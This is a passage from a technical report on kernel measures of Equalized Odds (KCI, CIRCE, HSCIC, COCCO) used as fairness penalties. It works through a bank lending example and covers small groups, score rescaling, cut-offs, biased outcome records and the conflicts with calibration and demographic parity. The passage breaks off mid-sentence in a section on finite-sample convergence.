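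The original version has another problem, which does affect penalties. Because Ä contains Y, the regression has to predict the features of Y from Y itself. The right answer is obvious, but kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel cannot represent it exactly. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, explain that the estimate becomes heavily biased at rare outcomes. Later versions use a product kernel on A and Y and keep the features of Y out of the regression. The operator is then

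$$C_{\mathrm{KCI}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(\phi(\hat Y)-\mu_{\hat Y\mid Y}\big)\otimes\phi_Y(Y)\otimes\big(\psi(A)-\mu_{A\mid Y}\big)\Big],$$

where the conditional mean embeddings μ are the average feature vectors at each person's outcome. The population value of KCI is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of this operator. It is zero exactly when Equalized Odds holds, provided the kernels are L²-universal, meaning that functions in their RKHSs can approximate any function with a finite mean square. Gaussian kernels have this property.

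He et al. describe the generalised covariance measure as nearly a special case of KCI. With linear kernels on Ŷ and A and a kernel on Y that always equals 1, the operator becomes the average product of residuals, which T estimates before normalisation. KCI squares this average, while T keeps its sign and divides by a standard error. With several components, KCI sums the squares over all pairs instead of taking the largest. A weighted version of the generalised covariance measure multiplies each product by w(Y), which corresponds to the kernel k_Y(y, y′) = w(y)w(y′).

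### CIRCE

KCI is awkward as a penalty because μ_{Ŷ|Y} changes whenever the model does. The one-sided form of Daudin's result makes that regression unnecessary, since only the function of A and Y has to be centred. Any centred function is some h minus its average given Y, so Equalized Odds is equivalent to

$$\mathbb E\Big[g(\hat Y)\,\big(h(A,Y)-\mathbb E[h(A,Y)\mid Y]\big)\Big]=0\qquad\text{for all } g \text{ and } h .$$

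Zhang and colleagues also listed this condition but based KCI on a version that centres both sides. The second regression adds little computation to a test, which runs once on fixed data.

*Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) uses a linear version of the one-sided condition as a penalty. For Equalized Odds, the penalty would be the absolute value of E[Ŷ(A − E[A | Y])]. Jiang and Veitch assume a discrete conditioning variable, so they subtract an average within each category instead of fitting a regression. They note that a value of zero is necessary but not sufficient for conditional independence. The expectation equals the average conditional covariance, so positive and negative covariances at different values of Y can cancel.

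Pogodin and colleagues kept the single regression and replaced the variables with feature vectors. With a product kernel on A and Y, the features of h are φ_Y(Y) ⊗ ψ(A). Subtracting their average given Y changes only the second factor, because φ_Y(Y) is constant once Y is known. The conditional independence regression covariance, or CIRCE, is the squared norm of the resulting operator:

$$C_{\mathrm{CIRCE}}=\mathbb E\Big[\phi(\hat Y)\otimes\phi_Y(Y)\otimes\big(\psi(A)-\mu_{A\mid Y}\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{CIRCE}=\|C_{\mathrm{CIRCE}}\|^2_{HS}.$$

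Their theorem states that, for bounded L²-universal kernels,

$$\mathrm{CIRCE}=0\iff\hat Y\perp A\mid Y .$$

If Equalized Odds holds, the expectation conditional on each outcome splits into a product whose factor for A is zero, so CIRCE is zero. Conversely, if CIRCE is zero, the one-sided condition holds for every g and h in the two RKHSs. For any δ > 0, any other g and h with finite mean squares lie within distance δ of functions in those spaces, and the expectation in the condition is at most 2δ(3δ + ‖g‖ + ‖h‖). Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the expectation is zero for these g and h too.

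A CIRCE value of zero means only that the features of Ŷ have zero covariance with the residual features. Pogodin and colleagues describe CIRCE as making the prediction independent of the residual features, which is a stronger condition. Full independence would rule out the perfect predictor in the bank example, where the residual of A reveals Y.

### Computing CIRCE during training

The method splits the data into a holdout set of M people, which it uses to regress A on Y, and a training set, from which it draws batches of B people. K denotes matrices of similarity between outcomes, L denotes matrices of similarity between attributes, and subscripts give their sizes. For example, K_{BM} contains the similarities between the outcomes in a batch and those in the holdout set.

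Before training:

1. For each candidate ridge parameter λ′ and bandwidth σ_Y, calculate the leave-one-out error of the regression on the holdout set. Keep the pair with the lowest error.
2. With that pair, compute $W_1=(K_{MM}+M\lambda' I)^{-1}$ and $W_2=W_1L_{MM}W_1$.

For each batch:

3. Compute the model's predictions and their B × B similarity matrix K_Ŷ, along with K_{BB}, K_{BM}, L_{BB} and L_{MB}.
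4. Compute the inner products between the residual feature vectors of A:

$$K^c_A=L_{BB}-K_{BM}W_1L_{MB}-(K_{BM}W_1L_{MB})^\top+K_{BM}W_2K_{BM}^\top .$$

5. Combine the matrices, where K_Y = K_{BB} and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CIRCE}}=\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[K_{\hat Y}\,(K_Y\odot K^c_A)\big].$$

6. Add λ times this number to the prediction loss and update the model.

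The leave-one-out error in step 1 measures how well the regression predicts each person's features when that person is missing from the data. Calculating it directly would take M separate regressions, but there is a shortcut. Let μ̂(y_i) be the fitted value for person i from the full holdout set, and let h_i be the weight that this value gives to the person's own features. Let p be the prediction from a regression without person i. Adding an imaginary person with outcome y_i and features p would not change that regression, because it already fits such a person perfectly. The full-data weights then give p = μ̂(y_i) − h_iψ(a_i) + h_i p, which rearranges to

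$$\psi(a_i)-p=\frac{\psi(a_i)-\hat\mu(y_i)}{1-h_i}.$$

One regression therefore provides all M leave-one-out errors. Using these errors also avoids overfitting. With a very narrow bandwidth, each person nearly determines their own fitted value, so the ordinary residuals are small, but the leave-one-out errors can still be large. For example, if a residual has length 0.1 and h_i is 0.9, the leave-one-out error has length 1.

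Step 4 expands the inner product between ψ(a_i) − μ̂(y_i) and ψ(a_j) − μ̂(y_j) into its four terms. Written out, the estimate in step 5 is a sum over pairs of people:

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i,j}k(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\;k_Y(y_i,y_j)\;(K^c_A)_{ij}.$$

Suppose two customers have similar incomes and both are much older than is typical for that income. Their entry in K^c_A is positive, so the penalty is lower if their predictions differ more. If one is unusually old for that income and the other unusually young, the entry is usually negative, and the penalty is lower if their predictions are more alike. Pairs of customers with very different incomes contribute little to the penalty. Only the first factor depends on the model, so the other two act as fixed weights during gradient descent.

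Pogodin and colleagues also give two variants of the estimator. One omits the i = j terms. If the kernel on Ŷ is Gaussian, these terms are the same for every model, so omitting them changes the penalty's value but not its gradient. The other replaces K_Ŷ with its centred version HK_ŶH, which makes the estimate exactly zero for a model that predicts the same value for everyone.

### Equal in the population, different in a sample

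With the same kernels, KCI and CIRCE have the same population value. Their operators differ only by the term that KCI subtracts from φ(Ŷ), and the law of iterated expectations shows that this term contributes nothing:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\mu_{\hat Y\mid Y}\otimes\phi_Y(Y)\otimes\big(\psi(A)-\mu_{A\mid Y}\big)\Big]
=\mathbb E\Big[\mu_{\hat Y\mid Y}\otimes\phi_Y(Y)\otimes\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\psi(A)-\mu_{A\mid Y}\mid Y\big]}_{0}\Big]=0 .$$

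The first two factors are constant given Y, so they come out of the inner expectation, leaving only the residual of A, which averages to zero at every value of Y. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues use the same argument to show that subtracting any function of Y from φ(Ŷ) does not change the operator. CIRCE, which subtracts nothing, therefore has the same operator as KCI, which subtracts the conditional average of φ(Ŷ) given Y.

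Take the model that approves 60% of repayers in group 0 and 90% in group 1, with all four combinations of group and outcome equally common. Use linear kernels on Ŷ and A and the equal-or-not kernel on Y. The residual of A is −½ or ½, and the repayers' entry in each operator is

$$\text{CIRCE: }\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\big(0.9\cdot\tfrac12-0.6\cdot\tfrac12\big)=0.0375,\qquad
\text{KCI: }\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\big(0.15\cdot\tfrac12+0.15\cdot\tfrac12\big)=0.0375 .$$

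KCI replaces the approval rates of 90% and 60% with their distances from the 75% average, and the result is the same.

The equality depends on the residuals averaging exactly zero at each outcome, which estimated residuals rarely do. The table shows how the entry of 0.0375 changes if the regression of A on Y puts group 1's share of repayers at 55% instead of 50%.

| Calculation | Repayers' entry |
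|---|---|
| CIRCE | 0.0188 |
| CIRCE with centred predictions | 0.0313 |
| KCI, correct regression of Ŷ | 0.0375 |
| KCI, regression of Ŷ too low by 5 points | 0.0363 |

CIRCE multiplies the error in the regression of A by the repayers' average approval rate, 75%. Centring reduces this factor to 25 percentage points, the difference between their rate and the overall rate of 50%. KCI multiplies the error in the regression of A by the remaining error in the regression of Ŷ. The second regression can therefore make the estimate more accurate even though it doesn't change the population value. This helps explain why He and colleagues consider CIRCE useful as a penalty but generally much worse than KCI as a test.

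### The kernel on the outcome

Both measures rely on the kernel k_Y to keep gaps at different outcomes from cancelling. Let C(y) be the cross-covariance operator between Ŷ and A among people with outcome y, and let Y′ be an independent copy of Y. The common population value is

$$\mathbb E_{Y,Y'}\big[k_Y(Y,Y')\,\langle C(Y),C(Y')\rangle\big].$$

This extends the earlier sum over pairs of outcomes to continuous outcomes and any kernels, so with a constant k_Y, conditional covariances of opposite sign can again cancel. A kernel that decays with distance gives most weight to pairs of people with similar outcomes, for which the conditional covariances usually have the same sign.

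For continuous outcomes, the right bandwidth depends on how quickly the dependence changes with Y. He and colleagues work out an example in which Y is standard normal and the residuals of the other two variables have variance 1 and covariance sin(βY). The covariance is positive at some outcomes and negative at others, and its average is zero. With linear kernels on those two variables and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ on Y, the population value is

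$$\tfrac12\,e^{-\beta^2}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+2}}\,\Big(e^{2\beta^2/(\sigma^2+2)}-1\Big).$$

| Bandwidth σ on Y | Slow alternation, β = 1 | Fast alternation, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |

A wide kernel mixes outcomes where the covariance has opposite signs. A narrow kernel avoids this but gives almost every pair of people a similarity near zero, so few pairs contribute. For the fast alternation, the value at σ = 0.3 is about 6,000 times the value at σ = 10.

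CIRCE's algorithm chooses a bandwidth σ_Y that predicts A well, then uses the same kernel as k_Y. He and colleagues argue that these two uses can need different bandwidths. For example, average age may change slowly with income, which favours a wide kernel, while a model's treatment of older customers changes sign several times over the same range, which favours a narrow one. He and colleagues choose k_Y separately, by maximising the ratio of the estimated KCI to its standard deviation on data that the test doesn't use.

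That choice suits a test of one fixed model. During training the disparities change, so a bandwidth that detects them at the start may miss those that remain later. Averaging Gaussian kernels with several bandwidths gives another valid kernel and would make the penalty depend less on any one bandwidth.

### How many regressions each measure needs

Every measure in the table needs a regression of A on Y, which can be run before training. The measures differ in which quantities must be re-estimated as the predictions change.

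| Measure | What it predicts from Y | Regressions before training | Regressions in each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSCIC | Features of A, of Ŷ and of the pair (Ŷ, A) | 1 | 2 |
| KCI | Features of A and of Ŷ | 1 | 1 |
| Generalised covariance measure | A and Ŷ themselves | 1 | 1 |
| CIRCE | Features of A | 1 | 0 |

Pogodin and colleagues therefore count three times as many regressions for HSCIC as for CIRCE, two of them inside the training loop. This count overstates the difference in computing time, because HSCIC's regressions can share their weights and so need only one B × B matrix inverse per batch. CIRCE needs no inverse during training, but step 4 multiplies matrices as large as the holdout set. One of the 2022 image experiments used batches of 1,024 images and a holdout set of 5,898. At those sizes, a single product in step 4 takes about 36 billion multiplications, while inverting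 a B × B matrix takes roughly one billion.

Random Fourier features reduce this computation by replacing a kernel's infinite feature vector with D random waves. The work per batch then grows with BD² + B²D, which is about 0.8 billion for D = 512, the number Pogodin and colleagues used with synthetic data. The method must still update matrices that involve the whole holdout set whenever it draws new waves, but it can do this once every several batches.

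CIRCE's more dependable advantage is that it estimates how A varies with Y from the whole holdout set, whatever the batch size. KCI and HSCIC also depend on regressions within each batch, and their gradients must pass through those regressions. The holdout records need only A and Y, so a bank could include past customers whose other details it no longer has, as long as they come from the same population as the training data.

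## What a low penalty says about error rates

A bank that trains a model with one of these penalties ends up with a small positive penalty value, such as 0.001. The error rates that correspond to this value depend on the measure, the group sizes and how the bank turns scores into decisions. If Ŷ, A and Y are all binary, simple formulas relate the penalty exactly to the error rates.

### The binary formulas

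Here, all three variables use the equal-or-not kernel. As before, Δ_y is the approval rate of group 1 minus that of group 0 among people with outcome y, and π_y is group 1's share of those people. The overall approval rate is q = P(Ŷ=1).

The equal-or-not kernel turns a binary variable into the feature vector (1, 0) or (0, 1). Among people with outcome y, the cross-covariance between the features of Ŷ and A is therefore

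$$c_y\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad c_y=\pi_y(1-\pi_y)\,\Delta_y .$$

The squared entries add up to 4c_y², which is HSCIC(y)². Averaging over outcomes gives the HSCIC penalty. In CIRCE, the features of Y give each outcome its own block of the operator. Each block is the matrix above multiplied by P(y), so squaring the entries also squares P(y).

For the normalised operator, COCCO, the kernel-free formula is the easiest starting point. At outcome y, group 1's approval rate differs from the average by (1 − π_y)Δ_y and group 0's by −π_yΔ_y, so the mean squared difference is π_y(1 − π_y)Δ_y². Rejection rates differ by the same amounts. The formula divides the first term by q and the second by 1 − q, and 1/q + 1/(1 − q) = 1/(q(1 − q)). The three results are

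$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{CIRCE}&=4\sum_y P(y)^2\,[\pi_y(1-\pi_y)]^2\,\Delta_y^2,\\
\mathbb E[\mathrm{HSCIC}^2]&=4\sum_y P(y)\,[\pi_y(1-\pi_y)]^2\,\Delta_y^2,\\
\|V_{\hat Y\ddot A\mid Y}\|^2&=\frac{1}{q(1-q)}\sum_y P(y)\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y)\,\Delta_y^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The three measures weight the same gaps differently. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
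| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Share in group 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Approved, group 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Approved, group 0 | 80% | 10% |
| Gap Δ_y | −0.20 | +0.10 |

The bank approves 382 people, so q = 0.382.

| Measure | From repayers | From defaulters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCE | 0.00066 | 0.00064 | 0.00129 |
| Mean squared HSCIC | 0.00164 | 0.00106 | 0.00270 |
| Squared COCCO norm | 0.01084 | 0.00534 | 0.01618 |

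The COCCO value is more than twelve times the CIRCE value for the same model, so a penalty weight λ that suits one measure will not suit the other. The gap among repayers is twice the gap among defaulters, but it accounts for only half of CIRCE because defaulters are more numerous and more evenly split between the groups, and CIRCE squares both factors.

COCCO also depends on q, and the same gaps give a higher value when the bank approves few people. This seems reasonable, since a 2-point gap matters more at a 5% approval rate than at 50%. But it also means a model can lower its penalty by approving more people. Raising q from 5% to 10% with the same gaps almost halves the COCCO value.

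### Small groups

Now suppose group 1 makes up only 2% of the repayers (8 of 400) and the approval rates stay the same. The factor π(1 − π) falls from 0.16 to 0.0196. The repayers' weight falls about 67-fold in CIRCE and HSCIC, which square this factor, and about 8-fold in COCCO, ignoring the small change in q.

The formulas also show how large a gap can remain under a given penalty. Each term is at most the total, so

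$$|\Delta_y|\le\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{CIRCE}}}{2P(y)\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y)},\qquad
|\Delta_y|\le\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb E[\mathrm{HSCIC}^2]}}{2\sqrt{P(y)}\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y)},\qquad
|\Delta_y|\le\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)\,\|V_{\hat Y\ddot A\mid Y}\|^2}{P(y)\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y)}} .$$

Suppose training brings each penalty down to a tenth of its total in the table above. The largest gap in true positive rates that could remain, with q still 0.382, is:

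| Measure | Penalty | Group 1 is 20% of repayers | Group 1 is 2% of repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCE | 0.00013 | 9 points | 72 points |
| Mean squared HSCIC | 0.00027 | 8 points | 66 points |
| Squared COCCO norm | 0.0016 | 8 points | 22 points |

A bank could therefore reject most of the creditworthy people in a small group and still report a low CIRCE.

Group size affects training as well as reporting. The prediction loss counts people one at a time, so the relevant quantity is how much the penalty falls when the model approves one more repayer from group 1. With N applicants in total and q held fixed, this is about

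$$\frac{8P(y)\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y)^2\,|\Delta_y|}{N}\ \text{ for CIRCE},\qquad \frac{2(1-\pi_y)\,|\Delta_y|}{N\,q(1-q)}\ \text{ for COCCO.}$$

Shrinking the group from 20% to 2% of repayers makes the first quantity about seven times smaller and the second slightly larger. The HSCIC version lacks the factor P(y) and shrinks as much as CIRCE. With COCCO, correcting a decision about someone in a small group lowers the penalty as much as before, even though the group adds little to the total.

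Small groups are common when a bank protects several attributes at once. If two independent attributes each cover 14% of repayers, only about 2% of repayers have both. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that common fairness methods often satisfy constraints on single attributes while leaving substantial violations for such intersections. A joint penalty includes the intersections but gives them little weight.

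One remedy is to reweight people within the penalty and leave the prediction loss alone. At outcome y, each member of group 1 gets weight 1/(2π_y) and each member of group 0 gets 1/(2(1 − π_y)), so both groups count equally. These weights depend only on A and Y. They do not change the distribution of Ŷ given A and Y, so the reweighted penalty is still zero exactly when Equalized Odds holds. Every π_y becomes ½, and the HSCIC penalty becomes

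$$\tfrac14\sum_y P(y)\,\Delta_y^2 .$$

For the bank this is 0.0055, whether group 1 makes up 20% or 2% of repayers. At 2%, though, each of the eight people in group 1 has weight 25 and everyone else has about 0.5, so the estimate depends heavily on chance. A continuous attribute such as age would need weights proportional to 1/p(a | y), which the bank would have to estimate and which become very large at rare ages.

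Another remedy is to look for the worst-treated group instead of averaging. The survey describes a method by Kearns and colleagues in which one algorithm trains the model while another searches for the subgroup with the largest violation. Finding that subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, but standard machine learning heuristics make it manageable in practice.

### Rescaled scores

Many models output a score, which the bank compares with a cut-off. If the kernel on Ŷ is linear, halving every score divides an unnormalised penalty by four, even though the scores depend on A as much as before.

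Training has a reason to shrink scores in this way. Let f be the best prediction of Y from the inputs, measured from its mean, with variance V and penalty D. Replacing f with sf adds (1 − s)²V to the squared error and changes the penalty to s²D. The total is smallest at

$$s=\frac{V}{V+\lambda D}.$$

If λD equals V, the scores shrink by half and the penalty falls by 75%, but nobody's rank changes. Training may find a better solution that also changes the ranks, but some of the fall in a reported penalty may still come from shrinkage alone.

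A Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth behaves similarly when the scores are close together. If every repayer scores 0.8 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, the squared MMD between them is 0.040 with σ = 1. Halving the scores reduces it to 0.010. The median rule that Liu and colleagues use for the bandwidth prevents this if the bank reapplies it as the scores change, because σ then halves too and every similarity stays the same.

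Li and colleagues point out a related problem with the kernel on A. Its parameters appear only in the penalty, so tuning them to lower the training objective would reduce HSIC without reducing unfairness. They solve this by normalising the attribute's features. With a rich enough kernel, the penalty is then the variance in the predictions that A can explain, whatever the kernel's parameters. But this variance still falls to a quarter when the scores halve, because the prediction side is not normalised.

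### Cut-offs

Hardt and colleagues note that if a score satisfies Equalized Odds exactly, so does any decision based on the score alone. The bank can therefore change its cut-off without checking for Equalized Odds again. The guarantee doesn't apply if a loan officer also considers other information, or if the bank sets a different cut-off for each group.

Near-independence guarantees much less about error rates than exact independence does. Suppose every repayer in group 0 scores 0.505 and every repayer in group 1 scores 0.495. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the squared MMD is 0.0001, yet a cut-off of 0.5 approves all the repayers in group 0 and none in group 1. A low MMD limits the difference between the groups' averages of smooth functions of the score, but a cut-off is a function with a jump, so no constant multiple of this MMD can bound the gap in approval rates at a single cut-off.

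Another choice of kernel makes the penalty easier to interpret. For scores between 0 and 1, let k(u, u′) be the smaller of u and u′. This equals the length of the range of cut-offs that both scores exceed, so the squared MMD at outcome y is

$$\|\mu_{0,y}-\mu_{1,y}\|^2=\int_0^1 \Delta_y(t)^2\,dt ,$$

where Δ_y(t) is the gap in approval rates at cut-off t. The penalty is then the squared gap averaged over all cut-offs. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) explains the general connection: kernels built from distances give an MMD whose square is half the energy distance, a standard statistical measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) uses such averages for demographic parity and allows some cut-offs to count more than others. A bank that expects to use a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 could put all the weight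 there.

An average can still hide a bad cut-off. In the example, the gap is 100 points for 1% of cut-offs and zero for the rest, so the penalty is only 0.01. The worst case is milder if the scores are spread out. Suppose neither group's score density exceeds M at outcome y. The gap can then change by at most M per unit of cut-off, so a gap of g at one cut-off requires sizeable gaps at nearby ones. This gives

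$$\int_0^1\Delta_y(t)^2\,dt\;\ge\;\frac{2g^3}{3M}.$$

With M = 2, a penalty of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 points, but the gap at the worst cut-off could be as large as 14 points. A bank should therefore also check the error rates at the cut-off it uses.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

So far, this report has treated Y as the true outcome, but training data contain only a record of that outcome. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studies COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The data show only whether police arrested someone again, and many offenders are never caught. FBI statistics cited in the paper show that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, error rates that are equal for the recorded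 outcome may be unequal for the true one.

When the recorded outcomes are wrong, the penalty can push a correct model towards mistakes. Suppose half of each group would repay and a model approves exactly those people, but the records wrongly list a quarter of group 1's repayers as defaulters. For every 1,000 people in group 1, the records show 625 defaulters, of whom the model approves 125. Its recorded false positive rate is therefore 20% in group 1 and zero in group 0. With groups of equal size, the mean squared HSCIC is about 0.0055, twice that of the bank with real gaps of 20 and 10 points.

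Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that this kind of error makes Equalized Odds rule out the best classifier. It does not change the true positive rates, because mislabelling removes group 1's repayers from the recorded repayers at random, and the model approves the same share of those who remain. Blum and Stangl therefore favour Equal Opportunity, a weaker criterion from Hardt and colleagues that equalises only the true positive rates. They show that, among classifiers that satisfy Equal Opportunity on the biased data, the one with the lowest error on that data is the best for the true outcomes. This holds, for example, if the mislabelled group makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people.

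The proof also assumes equal base rates, equal error rates for the best classifier in both groups, and unlimited data. Applying the idea to a kernel penalty would mean keeping only the term for repayers. That would leave real gaps in false positive rates unpenalised, so whether to do this depends on which records the bank distrusts.

Equalized Odds works better when people are missing from the data. If the data omit some of group 1's repayers at random, the error rates within each outcome stay the same. Blum and Stangl show that Equalized Odds then recovers the best classifier under the same condition as Equal Opportunity. Demographic parity fails here because the omission makes group 1's repayment rate look lower than it is.

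Li and colleagues instead assume that historical bias has corrupted the recorded outcomes. They therefore aim for demographic parity, which does not use Y, and do not treat accuracy on those outcomes as the final standard.

Hardt and colleagues concede a broader limit of Equalized Odds. It depends only on the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y, and situations that people would judge very differently can produce the same distribution. They defend the criterion on practical grounds, since outsiders often cannot see a model's features or training data, and going further requires subjective judgements or causal assumptions about particular features. That is a good reason to use Equalized Odds for an audit, but the audit will still be unreliable if the recorded outcomes are wrong.

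### The conflict with calibration

Another objection applies even when the records are perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions on a score that estimates the probability of a positive outcome:

- Among people with a given score in either group, the share with a positive outcome equals that score.
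- People with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people with the positive outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people with the negative outcome. Equalized Odds implies the last two because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups at each outcome.

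A short calculation shows why. Let s₁ and s₀ be the average scores of repayers and defaulters, which are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

$$p=p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\,(1-s_1+s_0)=s_0 .$$

If two different values of p satisfy this equation, both sides must be zero, so s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, then the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect.

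For a yes-or-no prediction, Chouldechova derives the conflict from an identity. Let PPV be the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with a positive prediction whose outcome is positive. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

In Chouldechova's data, from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Given these rates, if both groups had the same PPV and FNR, the false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If both groups had the same error rates instead, their PPVs would have to differ. The PPV for white defendants was 59%, so if Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, their PPV would be 70%.

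Supporters of calibration argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who knows that the same score implies different risks in different groups has an incentive to treat those groups differently. The bank in the first example faces this problem, because 95% of approved applicants repay in one group and 82% in the other. If the bank adjusted for the difference, its decisions would depend on the group as well as the score, and Equalized Odds would no longer be guaranteed.

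The reply is that error rates determine who bears the cost of mistakes. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and low-risk defendants the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then

$$(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\,(\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{Black}}-\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{white}}).$$

Keeping the PPVs equal and matching only the false positive rates would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%, a large loss of accuracy. Chouldechova therefore suggests that letting the PPVs differ may be preferable, at least in some cases. Kleinberg and colleagues take no side, while Hardt and colleagues argue that Equalized Odds encourages decision-makers to collect better data because it makes them bear the consequences of poor predictions about a group.

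### The conflict with demographic parity

For binary decisions that satisfy Equalized Odds, the difference in approval rates between the two groups equals the difference in their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. Ni and Huo's inequality extends this to learned representations and to models that satisfy Equalized Odds only approximately. It uses EO_k, the distance between the two groups' average features after reweighting group 1 to have group 0's base rate.

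Let μ_a be the mean embedding for group a and μ_{a,y} the one for its members with outcome y. Let p_{y|a} be the share of group a with outcome y. Splitting each group by outcome gives

$$\mu_0-\mu_1=\underbrace{p_{0\mid0}(\mu_{0,0}-\mu_{1,0})+p_{1\mid0}(\mu_{0,1}-\mu_{1,1})}_{\text{norm }=\ \mathrm{EO}_k}+(p_{0\mid0}-p_{0\mid1})(\mu_{1,0}-\mu_{1,1}).$$

The last term is the difference in base rates multiplied by how far apart the representation puts the two outcomes in group 1. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the sum is at least the difference between the norms of its two parts. Ni and Huo also show that ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖/(2√ν), where ν is an upper bound on k(u, u), is the largest demographic parity gap among predictors in a certain class 𝓗. These are the predictors (g + 1)/2 for functions g in the RKHS with norm at most 1/√ν. Together, these results give

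$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{DP}(h)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\sqrt\nu}\,\Big|\,|p_{0\mid0}-p_{0\mid1}|\;\|\mu_{1,0}-\mu_{1,1}\|-\mathrm{EO}_k\Big| .$$

When EO_k is near zero and the base rates differ, demographic parity can hold for every predictor in 𝓗 only if the representation carries almost no information about Y in group 1.

If we treat the decision of the bank's original model as the representation and use the equal-or-not kernel, then ν = 1. The base rates differ by 0.3, the distance between outcomes is √2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.99, and EO_k is zero. The bound is therefore 0.148, and it is exact here. The actual approval rates differ by 0.21. This gap can exceed the bound because the decision lies outside 𝓗, as the corresponding g has norm √2. The supremum is therefore not an upper limit on the gap for every decision a bank might make.

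Ni and Huo then bound a calibration measure from below by the demographic parity gap and conclude that calibration reduces accuracy even more. Their measure compares the joint distribution of outcome and score between groups, so it is positive whenever the base rates differ. With the bank's base rates, it equals 0.15 for the perfect predictor, even though that predictor is perfectly calibrated. Their inequality is correct for that measure but doesn't establish a conflict between accuracy and calibration in the usual sense.

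Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Liu and colleagues say that no fairness measure is universal and that the choice depends on the ethical, legal and technical context.

The strongest reply for Equalized Odds is that better inputs can reduce any loss of accuracy it causes. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes two limits on how accurate a fair model can be. One comes from the information in the inputs, and the other would remain even for a model given Y and A. The second limit lowers accuracy under demographic parity whenever base rates differ, but it disappears under Equalized Odds, which always permits the perfect predictor. Any loss of accuracy under Equalized Odds therefore comes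 from information missing from the inputs.

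## Estimating the measures from finite samples

Small training batches contain very few people for some of the comparisons that Equalized Odds requires. Suppose a bank trains on batches of 128 applicants, of whom 10% belong to a minority group and, independently, 20% would repay. A batch contains on average 128 × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 2.6 minority applicants who would repay. About 8% of batches contain none, and another 20% contain only one.

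If a model approves 80% of repayers in both groups, the groups' true positive rates are equal. But in a batch with three minority repayers and 23 other repayers, the estimated gap between those rates has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Squaring the estimated gap turns this noise into bias. The squared gap averages 0.06, as much as a real gap of 25 points would give without noise. For an approval rate p, this average is p(1 − p)(1/3 + 1/23), so training can also lower it by making the model approve almost every repayer or almost none. An estimator that leaves out comparisons of a person with themselves removes the bias but not the noise.

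If the outcome is categorical, the bank can compute the penalty on a separate batch with equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome. With 32 people from each, the standard error falls to 10 points. This sampling works well with a separate MMD for each outcome, because that measure doesn't depend on group sizes.

A continuous outcome has no such cells to sample from, so a regression estimate has to use data from people with similar outcomes. If incomes are spread evenly over $100,000 and the kernel on income has a bandwidth of $5,000, the similarities between one income and the 128 incomes in the batch add up to about 16. The batch therefore provides the equivalent of about 16 people at that income, of whom 1.6 belong to the minority. A wider kernel would include more people, but their outcomes would be less alike.

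This sharing relies on the data changing smoothly with the outcome. He and colleagues explain that kernel regression needs only a small MMD between the distributions at nearby outcomes. Suppose everyone who earns $30,000 is exactly 40 years old and everyone who earns $30,100 is 40.1. The two age distributions don't overlap, yet a Gaussian kernel with σ = 10 years gives a squared MMD of only 0.0001. Tests that shuffle data among people with similar outcomes typically need a stronger assumption, which this example violates.

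### How fast CIRCE's estimate converges

With M people in CIRCE's holdout set and B in a training batch, Pogodin and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is of order

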